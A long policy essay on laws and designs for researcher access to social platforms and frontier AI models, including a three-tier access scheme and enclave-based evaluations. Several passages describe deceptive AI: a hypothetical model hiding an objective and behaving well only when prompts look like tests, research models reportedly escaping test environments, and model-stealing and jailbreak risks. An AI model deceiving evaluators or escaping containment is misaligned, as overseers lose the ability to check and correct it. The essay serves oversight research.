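As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act gives outside organisations the most obvious role. In August, Freedman and Hadfield described a version that would license "Independent Verification Organizations" to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They named METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio among the groups with the necessary expertise. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for this approach. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version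 sets no binding federal safety standards.

Freedman and Hadfield hope that licensing will create a market for verification like the one for financial audits. This could pay for a lot of expertise outside the AI companies. But if companies choose their own verifiers, the market could also reward leniency, since strict verifiers might lose customers. Licensing therefore helps only if the regulator is willing to revoke licences.

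Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give them a strong reason to cooperate with the government's tests, and a similar requirement might have prevented the UK institute's disputes over access. The government could share the testing with outside researchers, but an approval requirement alone doesn't give them access.

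The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It comes closest to legally requiring the embedded evaluations that companies now offer voluntarily. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might lead them to seek outside testing on their own. But it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

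### Who gets the access?

Most of these rules give access to regulators and to auditors that the regulators or the companies choose. The DSA is the only binding law among them that lets researchers choose their own question and apply for access. The code also lets researchers apply, but the company judges their applications.

| Law or bill | Regulator | Chosen auditor | Researcher who applies on her own initiative |
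|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, for ChatGPT from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, for annual audits that OpenAI pays for | Yes, for data on systemic risks |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, potentially including weights and employee-level access | Yes, if the Commission appoints one | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Receives reports | Yes, before release | Yes, after release, if the company accepts her |
| California, SB 53 | Receives reports | Not required | No |
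| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Receives reports | Not required | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes | Licensed verifiers, in the August version | None reported |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Yes, before release | None reported | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes, with evaluators inside companies | None reported | None reported |

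## What makes an access right durable and usable?

An access right is *durable* if it survives a change of company policy, government or market. It is *usable* if an ordinary research team can get what it needs while it is still useful. An ordinary team might have two academics, a doctoral student, a two-year grant and no lawyer of its own.

Access can be durable or usable without being both. From 2021, Twitter let approved academics download up to 10 million posts a month for free. This access was very usable, but Twitter ended it in 2023. The DSA's right of access to non-public data should be much harder to take away because the EU would have to amend the act, but apparently nobody had received any data under it by mid-September 2026.

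### The three laws compared

The table's copyright entries cover only Article 3 of the EU directive, and its DMCA entries cover only the security-research exemption, because the other exceptions and exemptions differ in their details.

| Feature | Copyright: EU Article 3 | DMCA: security research | DSA: Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission or claim | Permission to copy, with a limited claim against technical blocks | Permission | Claim |
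| Who decides | Nobody in advance | The Librarian of Congress, for all researchers at once | The company for public data, a national regulator for non-public data |
| Eligibility | Research organisations and heritage institutions with lawful access | Anyone acting in good faith who owns the device or has the operator's permission | Independent researchers studying systemic risks in the EU, who need a research affiliation for non-public data |
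| Effect on contracts | Overrides terms that forbid mining | None | Prevents bans on scraping public data, on the Commission's reading |
| Effect on technical blocks | The owner must provide a way through, or the state must step in | The researcher may break the lock herself | The company must provide access |
| Deadlines | None | One chance to petition every three years | "Without undue delay" for public data, up to 175 working days for non-public data |
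| Remedy for refusal | A complaint or lawsuit over a technical block, depending on the country | None against the manufacturer | A complaint to a regulator, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Expiry | None | Three years, unless renewed | None for the law, but each approval covers one project |

*Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 175 working days for a data request, with 80 for the regulator's decision, 30 for any changes the company requests and 65 for mediation. But AlgorithmWatch's request for Google's data apparently passed that maximum in July 2026.

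A legal permission mostly works without a gatekeeper. A German university can start mining its journals without an official reading a proposal first. The law works equally well however many teams use it, but a permission can't make anyone hand over data.

If researchers have a legal claim to access, somebody has to check whether each applicant qualifies. Every application takes up the regulator's time, so access gets slower as more people apply, unless the regulator hires more staff.

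A gatekeeper decides on DMCA permissions once every three years. Some access rights don't need a gatekeeper. The DSA, for example, requires designated services to publish searchable archives of the advertisements they carry, which anyone can consult without applying. This works because advertisements are meant for the public. A regulator could hardly order a company to publish private messages this way, so somebody probably has to decide who sees sensitive data.

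### Does a statute beat goodwill?

Many platform researchers have concluded that they need a legal right of access because companies' goodwill doesn't last. Twitter's case seems to support them. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and it ended free access the following year. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the new prices as $100 a month for 10,000 posts and $5,000 a month for a million. For $5,000, academics got a tenth of what the free programme had allowed. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reports that the change ended many research projects and tools, including Botometer, which detected automated accounts.

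X's new owner could end free access for researchers because nothing obliged the company to keep it. The DSA's duties did not apply to X until late August 2023, after free access had ended, so the episode doesn't show that a statute would have saved it. The Commission fined X more than two years later, in December 2025, and a fine doesn't by itself give researchers any data.

Developers of language models also wanted posts as training data, which gave platforms a new reason to charge for them. Reddit, too, introduced charges in 2023. Burnat and Davidson found that restrictions on four platforms came within six months of new uses of AI. This is weak evidence of a connection, because companies launched AI features so often in 2023 that almost any decision would have fallen close to a launch.

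The closure of CrowdTangle is a better test of a statute. Researchers and journalists used the tool to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram until Meta closed it in August 2024, about a year after the DSA began to apply to both services. Article 40(12) requires access to public data but doesn't protect any particular tool, and Meta offered the Meta Content Library as a replacement. One researcher told Mimizuka and colleagues that it was "barely usable". He had to install special software, confirm his identity several times and work inside a virtual environment.

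The DSA seems to have improved access to CrowdTangle for one election, but it did not prevent the tool's closure. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly over its plan to close CrowdTangle without an adequate replacement. The next month, Meta added public dashboards to the tool for following the European Parliament elections in each of the 27 member states. It still closed CrowdTangle that summer.

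Researchers can also collect data without asking the company for it. Volunteers for New York University's Ad Observatory installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers behind the project, which also ended their access to CrowdTangle. The company said the extension collected other people's data without consent, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the commission replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

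The researchers needed Facebook accounts, so Facebook could stop their study even though volunteers had agreed to join it. The company had some reason to worry about outsiders harvesting data, given the Cambridge Analytica scandal three years earlier. A right to data would have helped the researchers only partly, since they wanted to collect advertisements independently of Facebook. A safe harbor against account suspension would have helped them more.

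X has sued two research groups. In 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts for research criticising the platform. A California judge dismissed the case in March 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. X appealed, and the appeal judges seemed sceptical of its arguments at a hearing on 30 September 2026. One doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

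X also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, over a report that found advertisements for popular brands next to extremist posts (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid*, 2025). X brought further cases in Ireland and Singapore, and an American appeals court let those continue in December 2025. Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars on the litigation (Bloomberg Law, *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters*, 2025). In April 2026, a Texas judge ordered the group to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026).

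These cases show that a research group can lose years to a lawsuit even while winning it. They are weaker evidence for access statutes. X says the Media Matters report damaged its business, and a right to collect data wouldn't protect anyone from that accusation. A contract override might have defeated X's complaint about scraping, but the Center initially won without one, partly because California lets judges quickly dismiss lawsuits that target speech. Both groups also campaign on what they find, so X might have treated a university team differently.

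On this evidence, access required by statute survives a company's change of mind better than voluntary access does, but statutes haven't yet given researchers better access. For several years, Twitter voluntarily gave academics more than Article 40 has given them so far. A statute might even encourage companies to offer only the legal minimum, though the DSA doesn't stop them from offering more. The main advantage of a statute is that researchers can complain to a regulator with the power to investigate and impose a fine.

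### Forms, money and slow regulators

A company that must accept applications can still make applying difficult. *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* (Correia de Carvalho, 2024) examined the application forms platforms wrote for Article 40. Google accepted only researchers based in the EU, although the DSA has no such rule. TikTok asked for a summary of the literature review. YouTube, TikTok, Meta and LinkedIn wanted a copy of the results before publication, which the DSA doesn't require.

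Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed 180 researchers in 2024 and found that many had never applied for access, often because they didn't know they could. TikTok had rejected ten of the 21 who applied to it and accepted none. It later approved most of the applications in the Collaboratory's tracker. TikTok may have improved under pressure from the Commission, but the survey and tracker samples are both small and self-selected.

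Approval doesn't guarantee usable data either. One researcher used TikTok's API to request every video a politician had posted in September. The politician's profile showed 12 videos, but the API returned 10 on the first attempt and 9 on the second. A researcher who hadn't checked by hand would have unknowingly drawn conclusions from incomplete data.

Researchers who apply for non-public data mostly don't have to use the companies' forms, but they do have to wait for a regulator to act. If the regulator is late, the company hasn't broken any duty. The researchers could perhaps sue the regulator over the delay, but few teams with a two-year grant would try.

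Money also affects who can use these laws. One American academic told Mimizuka and colleagues that his university's lawyers had probably spent several weeks or even a few months settling an agreement with Meta. A civil society researcher in Latin America chose not to apply to TikTok, to save time and resources.

The UK's Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, a group of independent experts, asked for funding for technical skills, secure data environments and institutional support (Orben, Dommett and colleagues, 2026, *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms*). The request seems sensible, though the evidence for it is mostly researchers' own accounts. Nobody seems to have compared funded and unfunded teams' success in getting data.

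### Political pressure

Governments can discourage research without changing any access law. In 2023 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the programme lost its funding and leadership under pressure from the inquiry and private lawsuits, then wound down.

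In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. An internal memorandum listed examples, including fining platforms and demanding private user data to check that platforms followed content moderation policies. Read broadly, these examples could cover a European official who approves a request under Article 40.

The Commission's fine on X that December led to further action. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Two weeks later he declared Imran Ahmed deportable. Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and was living in the United States as a permanent resident. On 23 December, Rubio barred five people from the country:

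- Ahmed himself
- Clare Melford, who leads the Global Disinformation Index
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps people targeted by online abuse
- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about penalties under EU law.

The department also told consular officers to check whether H-1B visa applicants had worked on fact-checking, content moderation or online safety. Technology companies often use these visas to hire foreigners.

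The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Researchers had founded it in 2022, after Meta's action against the New York University team. It said that some members who weren't US citizens had narrowed their research, avoided conferences or planned to leave the country. It had also suspended its own in-person events in the United States. A plaintiff has an incentive to emphasise such harm, but suspended events and extra spending are fairly concrete evidence of it.

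On 14 July the court suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the law on how federal agencies make decisions. In November the judge clarified that the suspension also covered a disputed paragraph, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The final ruling could still uphold the policy. Article 40 remains open to researchers in the United States, but those on visas may hesitate to use it.

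The EU has faced trade pressure over its digital rules too. Seiling and colleagues noted that the Commission adopted its rules on non-public data shortly before an August 2025 deadline in trade talks with the United States. Later in August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In December, after the fine on X, the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies.

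Article 40 survived all this, and the Commission fined X after Trump's threat, which is fairly good evidence that the statute is durable. Pressure could still have made enforcement more cautious in ways outsiders can't see. Seven months after its preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, the Commission had apparently fined neither over public data, but ordinary slowness would explain this just as well.

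### The UK's power to create a scheme

The UK passed a law on researcher access in 2025, but researchers have not gained any new access from it. *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services*, by the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act lets the government make regulations for an access scheme "if it chooses to do so". The science ministry, DSIT, had recommended a "broad regulation-making power".

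In Hohfeld's terms, the 2025 act gives the government a power, and researchers get neither a permission nor a claim until the government uses it. A British academic who asks TikTok for internal data under the act has no more right to it than she had in 2024.

Ofcom published its options for a scheme in July 2025. On 30 March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government had not yet published a consultation on the regulations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). In June, Orben and colleagues reported little visible progress and no implementation plan.

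The taskforce's final report in September recommended clearer guidance on scraping, better ways for people to donate their own data, and an independent body to manage access to the rest (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The guidance could come fairly soon. The new body would take much longer because the government still has to decide how to govern, fund and build it, according to the report's lead author (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

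Ofcom already has the right to demand data for its own work. In February 2026 it asked Meta, TikTok and X for figures including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost in October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). A researcher who wanted the same figures would have to rely on Ofcom to publish them.

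The DSA also left important details to later regulations. The Commission issued these rules late, but the DSA required it to write them, as Correia de Carvalho stressed in 2024.

The case for the British approach is that the government can learn from the EU's difficulties before it commits itself and can usually change regulations more easily than an act of Parliament. But it can also give in to pressure by doing nothing. Figueiredo (2025), in *Platforms face UK push for researcher data access*, suggested that ministers might be wary of imposing new duties on American platforms. If so, they can quietly leave their power to make regulations unused, whereas the EU would have to repeal Article 40 in public.

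### Which features does the evidence support?

The features below run from the best supported to the least.

1. The company can't end the access on its own. Twitter and Meta both withdrew access that researchers relied on, and Twitter did so soon after a change of owner. This is the strongest evidence, although no comparable platform kept its access open under a statute throughout.
2. The company can't use its terms of service to forbid the research or punish it. Facebook closed accounts and X sued over scraping, so the threat is real. EU copyright law already has a contract override, but nobody has measured how much research it has made possible.
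3. Lawmakers create the right themselves or require someone else to do so. The EU eventually got its rules on non-public data and the UK still has none, though this is a comparison of only two cases.
4. Someone other than the company decides who qualifies. Companies' forms and unexplained rejections are a good argument against letting them choose. But regulators have not yet shown that they can do the job faster.
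5. Missing a deadline has consequences. Article 40's time limits passed without producing data, which suggests that a deadline alone is too weak. None of the three laws gives researchers an automatic remedy for delay, so there is no direct evidence that one would work.
6. Researchers and regulators have enough money and staff. This is very plausible, but most of the support comes from people who would receive the money.
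7. The right doesn't expire. Renewal takes a lot of work and can fail, as it did for the exemption on video game controllers. But the security-research exemption has survived every round since 2015, so an expiry date doesn't necessarily make a right short-lived.

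## What would a right to study frontier models look like, and what speaks against it?

The best test of such a right is a realistic request from alignment researchers. Suppose a team at a Dutch university suspects that the model behind ChatGPT is concealing an objective it acquired in training. The model seems to write whatever an automatic grader would reward, even when users want something else, but it behaves perfectly whenever a prompt looks like a test. Sending more prompts may not settle the question because, as Apollo Research argued in May 2026, a deceptive model that recognises tests can appear harmless in them.

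So the team asks OpenAI for the activations from one layer of the deployed model on 3,000 prompts. It also asks to run those prompts on two checkpoints, one from just before reinforcement learning and one from the end of it. If a suspicious internal pattern appears only in the later checkpoint, reinforcement learning probably produced it.

### One request, four routes

Under the EU's copyright exception, the team qualifies as a research organisation with a scientific purpose, but it fails the lawful access requirement because it can lawfully access only ChatGPT's replies.

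An American partner could try to use the DMCA exemption for security research. She would not qualify, because the exemption requires her to own the device or have the operator's permission, and OpenAI operates the servers. Her research might also fall outside the exemption because a hidden objective may not count as a security flaw.

The team gets further under Article 40, which applies to ChatGPT from January 2027. It can't use the route for public data, because nobody publishes activations. It meets the eligibility rules for non-public data, but must also link its suspicion to a systemic risk. It may not be able to do so unless the deception also harms users, for example by misleading them about medicines.

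The request most likely fails when the regulator and OpenAI settle what data OpenAI must provide. The activations don't exist yet, and OpenAI could offer its own test results in place of the checkpoints. The team might wait most of a year for results it can't check.

A voluntary program could give the team almost everything it wants, since Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already covers selected checkpoints. But the team's request fails because OpenAI chooses whom to admit. It picked four organisations for its first round and doesn't have to answer requests from others. Even if OpenAI admitted the team, they would still have to agree on what the researchers could see and publish.

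To cover this request, a right would have to require the company to run experiments as well as share records it already holds. None of the three research access laws clearly does that.

### A right in three tiers

One possible design has three tiers, with stricter conditions for deeper access. It could apply only to large developers, such as those above California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The deadlines in the table are illustrative.

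| | Protection for testing | Research interface | Deep access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone who follows published rules for good-faith testing | Any team with a research question, adequate security, disclosed funding and no stake in an AI developer | A vetted team whose question the interface can't answer |
| Who decides | Nobody in advance | A university or public body that the company doesn't control | A regulator, with advice from technical experts |
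| What the company provides | No lawsuits or account bans over the testing | A fixed version of the model, with word probabilities, chain of thought, fine-tuning and compressed activations | The means to run approved code on checkpoints, training data and logs in a secure setting |
| Deadline | 10 working days to settle a dispute over an account | 20 working days, after which the standard interface opens automatically | 60 working days for a decision, then 20 for the company to provide access |
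| Publication | Free, after up to 30 working days for the company to fix a dangerous flaw | The same, with no company veto | A public report, with the regulator deciding on redactions |
| Appeal | To an independent reviewer, then a court | To the regulator | To an independent tribunal, for either side |
| Funding | Companies pay for the reviewer | Companies provide a free quota | A levy on large developers, with grants for small teams |

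### Protection for good-faith testing

This tier would write into law the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 as promises for companies to make. A company would agree not to bring DMCA claims, to treat the testing as authorised under the CFAA, and to waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith. It would also reinstate accounts it had wrongly penalised, and it could not restrict research because the work went against the company's interests.

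The researcher would have duties too. She would test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service. If she came across other people's confidential data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies.

A safe harbor gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides whether they acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision in their policies for security researchers, so either could in principle have withdrawn protection from someone whose findings it disliked. Longpre and colleagues wanted protection to depend on a researcher's conduct, which she could defend in court if necessary.

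Companies have since extended some protections to outside researchers. OpenAI expanded its safe harbor to cover "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice later that year promised not to retaliate against the evaluators they admit.

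HackerOne published a standard version of these promises in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support a researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Researchers would have only one set of terms to learn.

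But HackerOne offers the framework only to its customers, and the framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank adopts it for a chatbot built on another company's model, the bank can authorise tests of the chatbot, but it can't promise that the model's developer won't suspend the researcher's account.

A law would bind companies that don't allow research voluntarily. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that several companies would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. Klyman and colleagues suggested using the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), a proposed US law on researchers' access to social media companies. Section 9 of the bill contains a safe harbor for social media research. They thought this safe harbor probably excluded services such as OpenAI's API, so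 Congress would have to add generative AI explicitly.

Lawmakers would also have to deal with criminal law, because a company that waives its right to sue researchers still can't stop a prosecutor from charging them. For example, a researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material could commit a crime if it does.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group of co-authors, deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes a standard reporting form, disclosure programs that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A shared system is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

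The 30-day limit in the table comes from the EU's code. The 2024 proposal allowed a longer period, usually 90 days, which may suit flaws that are hard to fix. A researcher who finds that a chatbot recommends worse jobs to people with foreign names shouldn't have to wait to publish, since the result wouldn't help attackers.

For the Dutch team, this tier would make its existing tests safer but would not supply any activations.

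### A guaranteed research interface

The interface would give researchers the access they most often need beyond an ordinary account, including a model that stays the same. Companies update and retire their models, so a team that repeats an experiment six months later may unknowingly test a different system. The interface would therefore keep each major version available for a set period, perhaps two years after release.

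It would also let researchers request activations in compressed form, like the 256 numbers per reply in the lie-detection experiment. This would satisfy the first half of the Dutch team's request, because the team could write its own prompts, choose a layer and receive the activations without anyone approving its hypothesis.

Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies decide who gets access. The University of Michigan has acted as a similar intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Each institution would receive its own API keys, authorise its own researchers and answer for any misuse. They acknowledged that a company might work only with a few friendly institutions. A statute could prevent this by requiring companies to accept every institution that a public body has accredited.

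Published criteria matter just as much. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that a White House framework for evaluating frontier models would keep secret its criteria, its "trusted partners" and the companies it covers. Outside scholars would have no way to check the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also argues for independent assessment and published criteria for trusted partners.

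Opening access automatically if a reviewer has not replied within 20 working days would give the deadline a consequence, which Article 40's deadlines lack. This rule should apply only to the standard interface. A model without safeguards could do real damage if misused, so it should not be released just because an overworked reviewer did not reply in time.

### Vetted deep access

Answering some questions requires checkpoints, training data or internal records. Thorsten Holz, a computer security researcher, argued in *Science* for opening such material to outsiders after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations. He wrote in *Who checks what AI can do?* that people outside the companies could not have discovered, reproduced or verified these events.

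Researchers can sometimes study such material without seeing it. PySyft, software developed by the non-profit OpenMined, lets them run queries on hidden data or models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early pilot with the video platform Dailymotion. Researchers wrote their code using mock data, Dailymotion reviewed it, and the code then ran on the real records. The researchers found that the platform's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

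A model needs more protection, because both sides may have something to hide. The company wants to protect its weights, while the evaluator doesn't want the company to see the test questions and train on them. PySyft handles this with a *secure enclave*, a sealed computing environment that shields its contents even from the people who run the machine. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out the procedure:

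1. The company prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and the test code.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software, so both can check what is running.
4. Both upload their material, then review and approve the code.
5. The code runs, and the evaluator receives the agreed results.

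Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) tried this in 2024 with GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. The evaluation took less than two hours after setup. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first use with a company's secrets. AVERI, an auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

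The pilot is encouraging but modest, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model from an earlier generation and the evaluators only sent it prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents secrecy mainly as a way to keep test questions out of training. That solves a real problem for evaluators, but secrecy by itself doesn't let them learn more about a model than they could through an API.

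The Dutch team could use the same method for deeper work by writing code that loads each checkpoint, runs the 3,000 prompts, records one layer's activations and looks for the suspicious pattern. The enclave would release only the agreed measurements. The team would also want proof that OpenAI had supplied the right checkpoints. Beers and Toner mention checks that the model has not been swapped for another as a possible future feature.

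These tools don't oblige a company to take part. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could approve or reject every question. They therefore propose legislation as a backstop for important research that a company would rather decline. PATA offers a template, because it would require social media companies to provide internal information for projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. For frontier models, the regulator could review the code and order the company to run it.

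The regulator should probably host the enclave too. *Double Blind Evals* notes that whoever launches it can also switch it off, and a company under investigation shouldn't have that power.

An enclave suits a planned calculation better than an open-ended investigation. If the team needs to know why engineers changed the training in March, it will have to read documents and talk to people. So some deep access would still happen in company offices, on terms like those of an embedded evaluator.

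### Objections that count only against deep access

Only the third tier carries a risk of weight theft. A company can't recall stolen weights, and a foreign government might try to recruit a doctoral student on an approved project. The best reply is that researchers don't need to hold the weights. If the Dutch team took away 256 numbers for each of 3,000 replies, it would have 768,000 numbers per checkpoint, while a frontier model probably has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Reviewers would still have to check that the code didn't secretly export anything else. Moving the weights to an outside enclave also gives attackers another target, so the company's own data centre may be safer for the largest models.

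Trade secrets are harder to protect. A rival could compare two checkpoints to see how much a company gained from reinforcement learning. Lawmakers can exclude anyone with ties to a competitor and limit what leaves the secure setting. But if a secret training method taught the model to deceive graders, the team can't fully explain that finding without describing the method. A regulator would have to decide how much the public needs to know, and could give the full findings to other vetted teams so they can check the work.

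Privacy is an objection to this tier only when researchers want usage logs or training data. The Dutch team writes its own prompts, so it wouldn't see customers' conversations. A model can repeat personal details from its training data, but any customer's prompts could also cause that. Some projects do need logs, but the Dailymotion pilot shows that researchers can sometimes study private records without reading them.

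American constitutional law is also mainly a problem for deep access. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to compensate a company whose secrets it discloses. Monsanto lost its claim over data it had submitted to get permission to sell pesticides, knowing that the government might disclose them. AI developers, however, generally need no permission to sell their models. A law that kept the secrets confidential would be easier to defend than one that made them public.

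Requiring companies to admit researchers to their offices could also count as a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by forcing them to admit union organisers. It added that government health and safety inspections would generally not count as takings. Congress could therefore reduce the risk by having researchers work as part of a regulator's inspection, or by giving them access through an enclave instead of in company offices.

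Companies could also argue that mandatory access violates their freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The best reply is that showing a researcher activations and checkpoints doesn't force a company to state an opinion. This seems a good argument, but no court appears to have applied it to AI models.

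The first tier is much safer from these challenges because it mostly limits lawsuits and account closures. The research interface falls in between, since it would still make companies offer a service they might not want to provide.

### Objections to wider testing

Other objections also apply to the lower tiers. A competitor could use a research account to copy a model by collecting its replies and training another model on them. Word probabilities make some kinds of copying easier. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and others used these probabilities, and a setting that adjusts them, to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20.

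The answer to this objection is that companies already sell model outputs to the public, and that quotas and traceable keys make the research interface a poor place to collect millions more. The interface could also return rounded or partial probabilities, as long as researchers knew this. The Carlini paper also supports the case for outside testing, because the researchers reported the flaw and companies changed their systems in response.

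Dangerous capabilities raise a more serious concern. A published jailbreak can help people who lacked the skill to find it, and a model without safeguards could be dangerous if a researcher's key leaked. Klyman and colleagues therefore went too far in arguing that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. They argued more convincingly that a safe harbor protects only people who follow strict rules, which can include reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Under the design here, most researchers would use a model with its safeguards intact, and those who needed to test whether it could help with biological weapons would go through the vetting for deep access.

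Bad actors could also pretend to be researchers. A company that sees a thousand attempts to obtain malware can't easily tell which come from criminals and which from researchers, and a criminal who is caught might claim good faith. Judging people by their conduct helps, because anyone who sold the malware or never reported the flaw would lose the protection, whatever their job title. The company could still pause an account while an independent reviewer looked at the case. Researchers who wanted to avoid interruptions could register their projects in advance.

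Cost is a concern for both the interface and deep access. Running the Dutch team's prompts on the deployed model and both checkpoints would cost $180 if a reply averaged 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) and a million tokens cost $20. The company would spend far more on engineers to restore the checkpoints, review the code and answer questions. A levy could spread the cost, and the revenue threshold would spare small developers. Demand might be manageable, judging by the few early applications for non-public data under Article 40. But an easier procedure would attract more applications, so the regulator's budget would need to grow with its workload.

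### Access is not evidence

Even a generous right might produce little knowledge. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this objection in its title and discusses how to make the results of the companies' September pledges useful. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, gives a more detailed version in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. In her view, the science therefore does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing".

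The Dutch team could run into this problem. If its detector responds strongly to the later checkpoint and hardly at all to the earlier one, the later checkpoint might have a hidden objective, or the detector might be responding to a change in writing style. The probes in the lie-detection experiment failed badly on unfamiliar lies, so a strong response wouldn't be enough to show a hidden objective.

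*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. A regulator could ask researchers who apply for deep access to answer both questions before they start. The Dutch team, for example, might commit to testing its detector on prompts where reinforcement learning had changed the model's style but graders had no influence on the answer. If the detector still responded, the team would have to drop its conclusion.

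Apollo Research proposes starting from the developer's own safety claims and trying to verify or falsify them. This gives an assessment a clear result. But it also gives the company some control over the agenda, because the company chooses what to claim. Researchers should therefore be able to investigate other questions too.

The objection supports requiring sound methods, but it is a poor reason to delay access until they exist. Researchers can develop some of these methods on open-weight models, but must test them on frontier models to learn whether they work there. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues more generally that governments that want evidence before regulating should first make risks easier to identify and study. It notes that demands for more evidence also helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels.

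### A few strong evaluators or a broad right?

Some of the money and effort might do more good if it went to a few expert organisations. Few people have the skills to find a model's hidden objective. An organisation that returns to the same company every few months learns how the company's systems work, and the company can watch a few visitors more closely than many. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that one well-funded group can find serious weaknesses in a company's safety case. Apollo Research warns that access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if developers ignore their findings.

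But a small group that depends on companies for access has reasons to avoid offending them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this argument about the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. He says the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but, he says, doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Tighter rules could fix these gaps, but he thinks the standard can't remove the risk that an evaluator will soften a report to get invited back.

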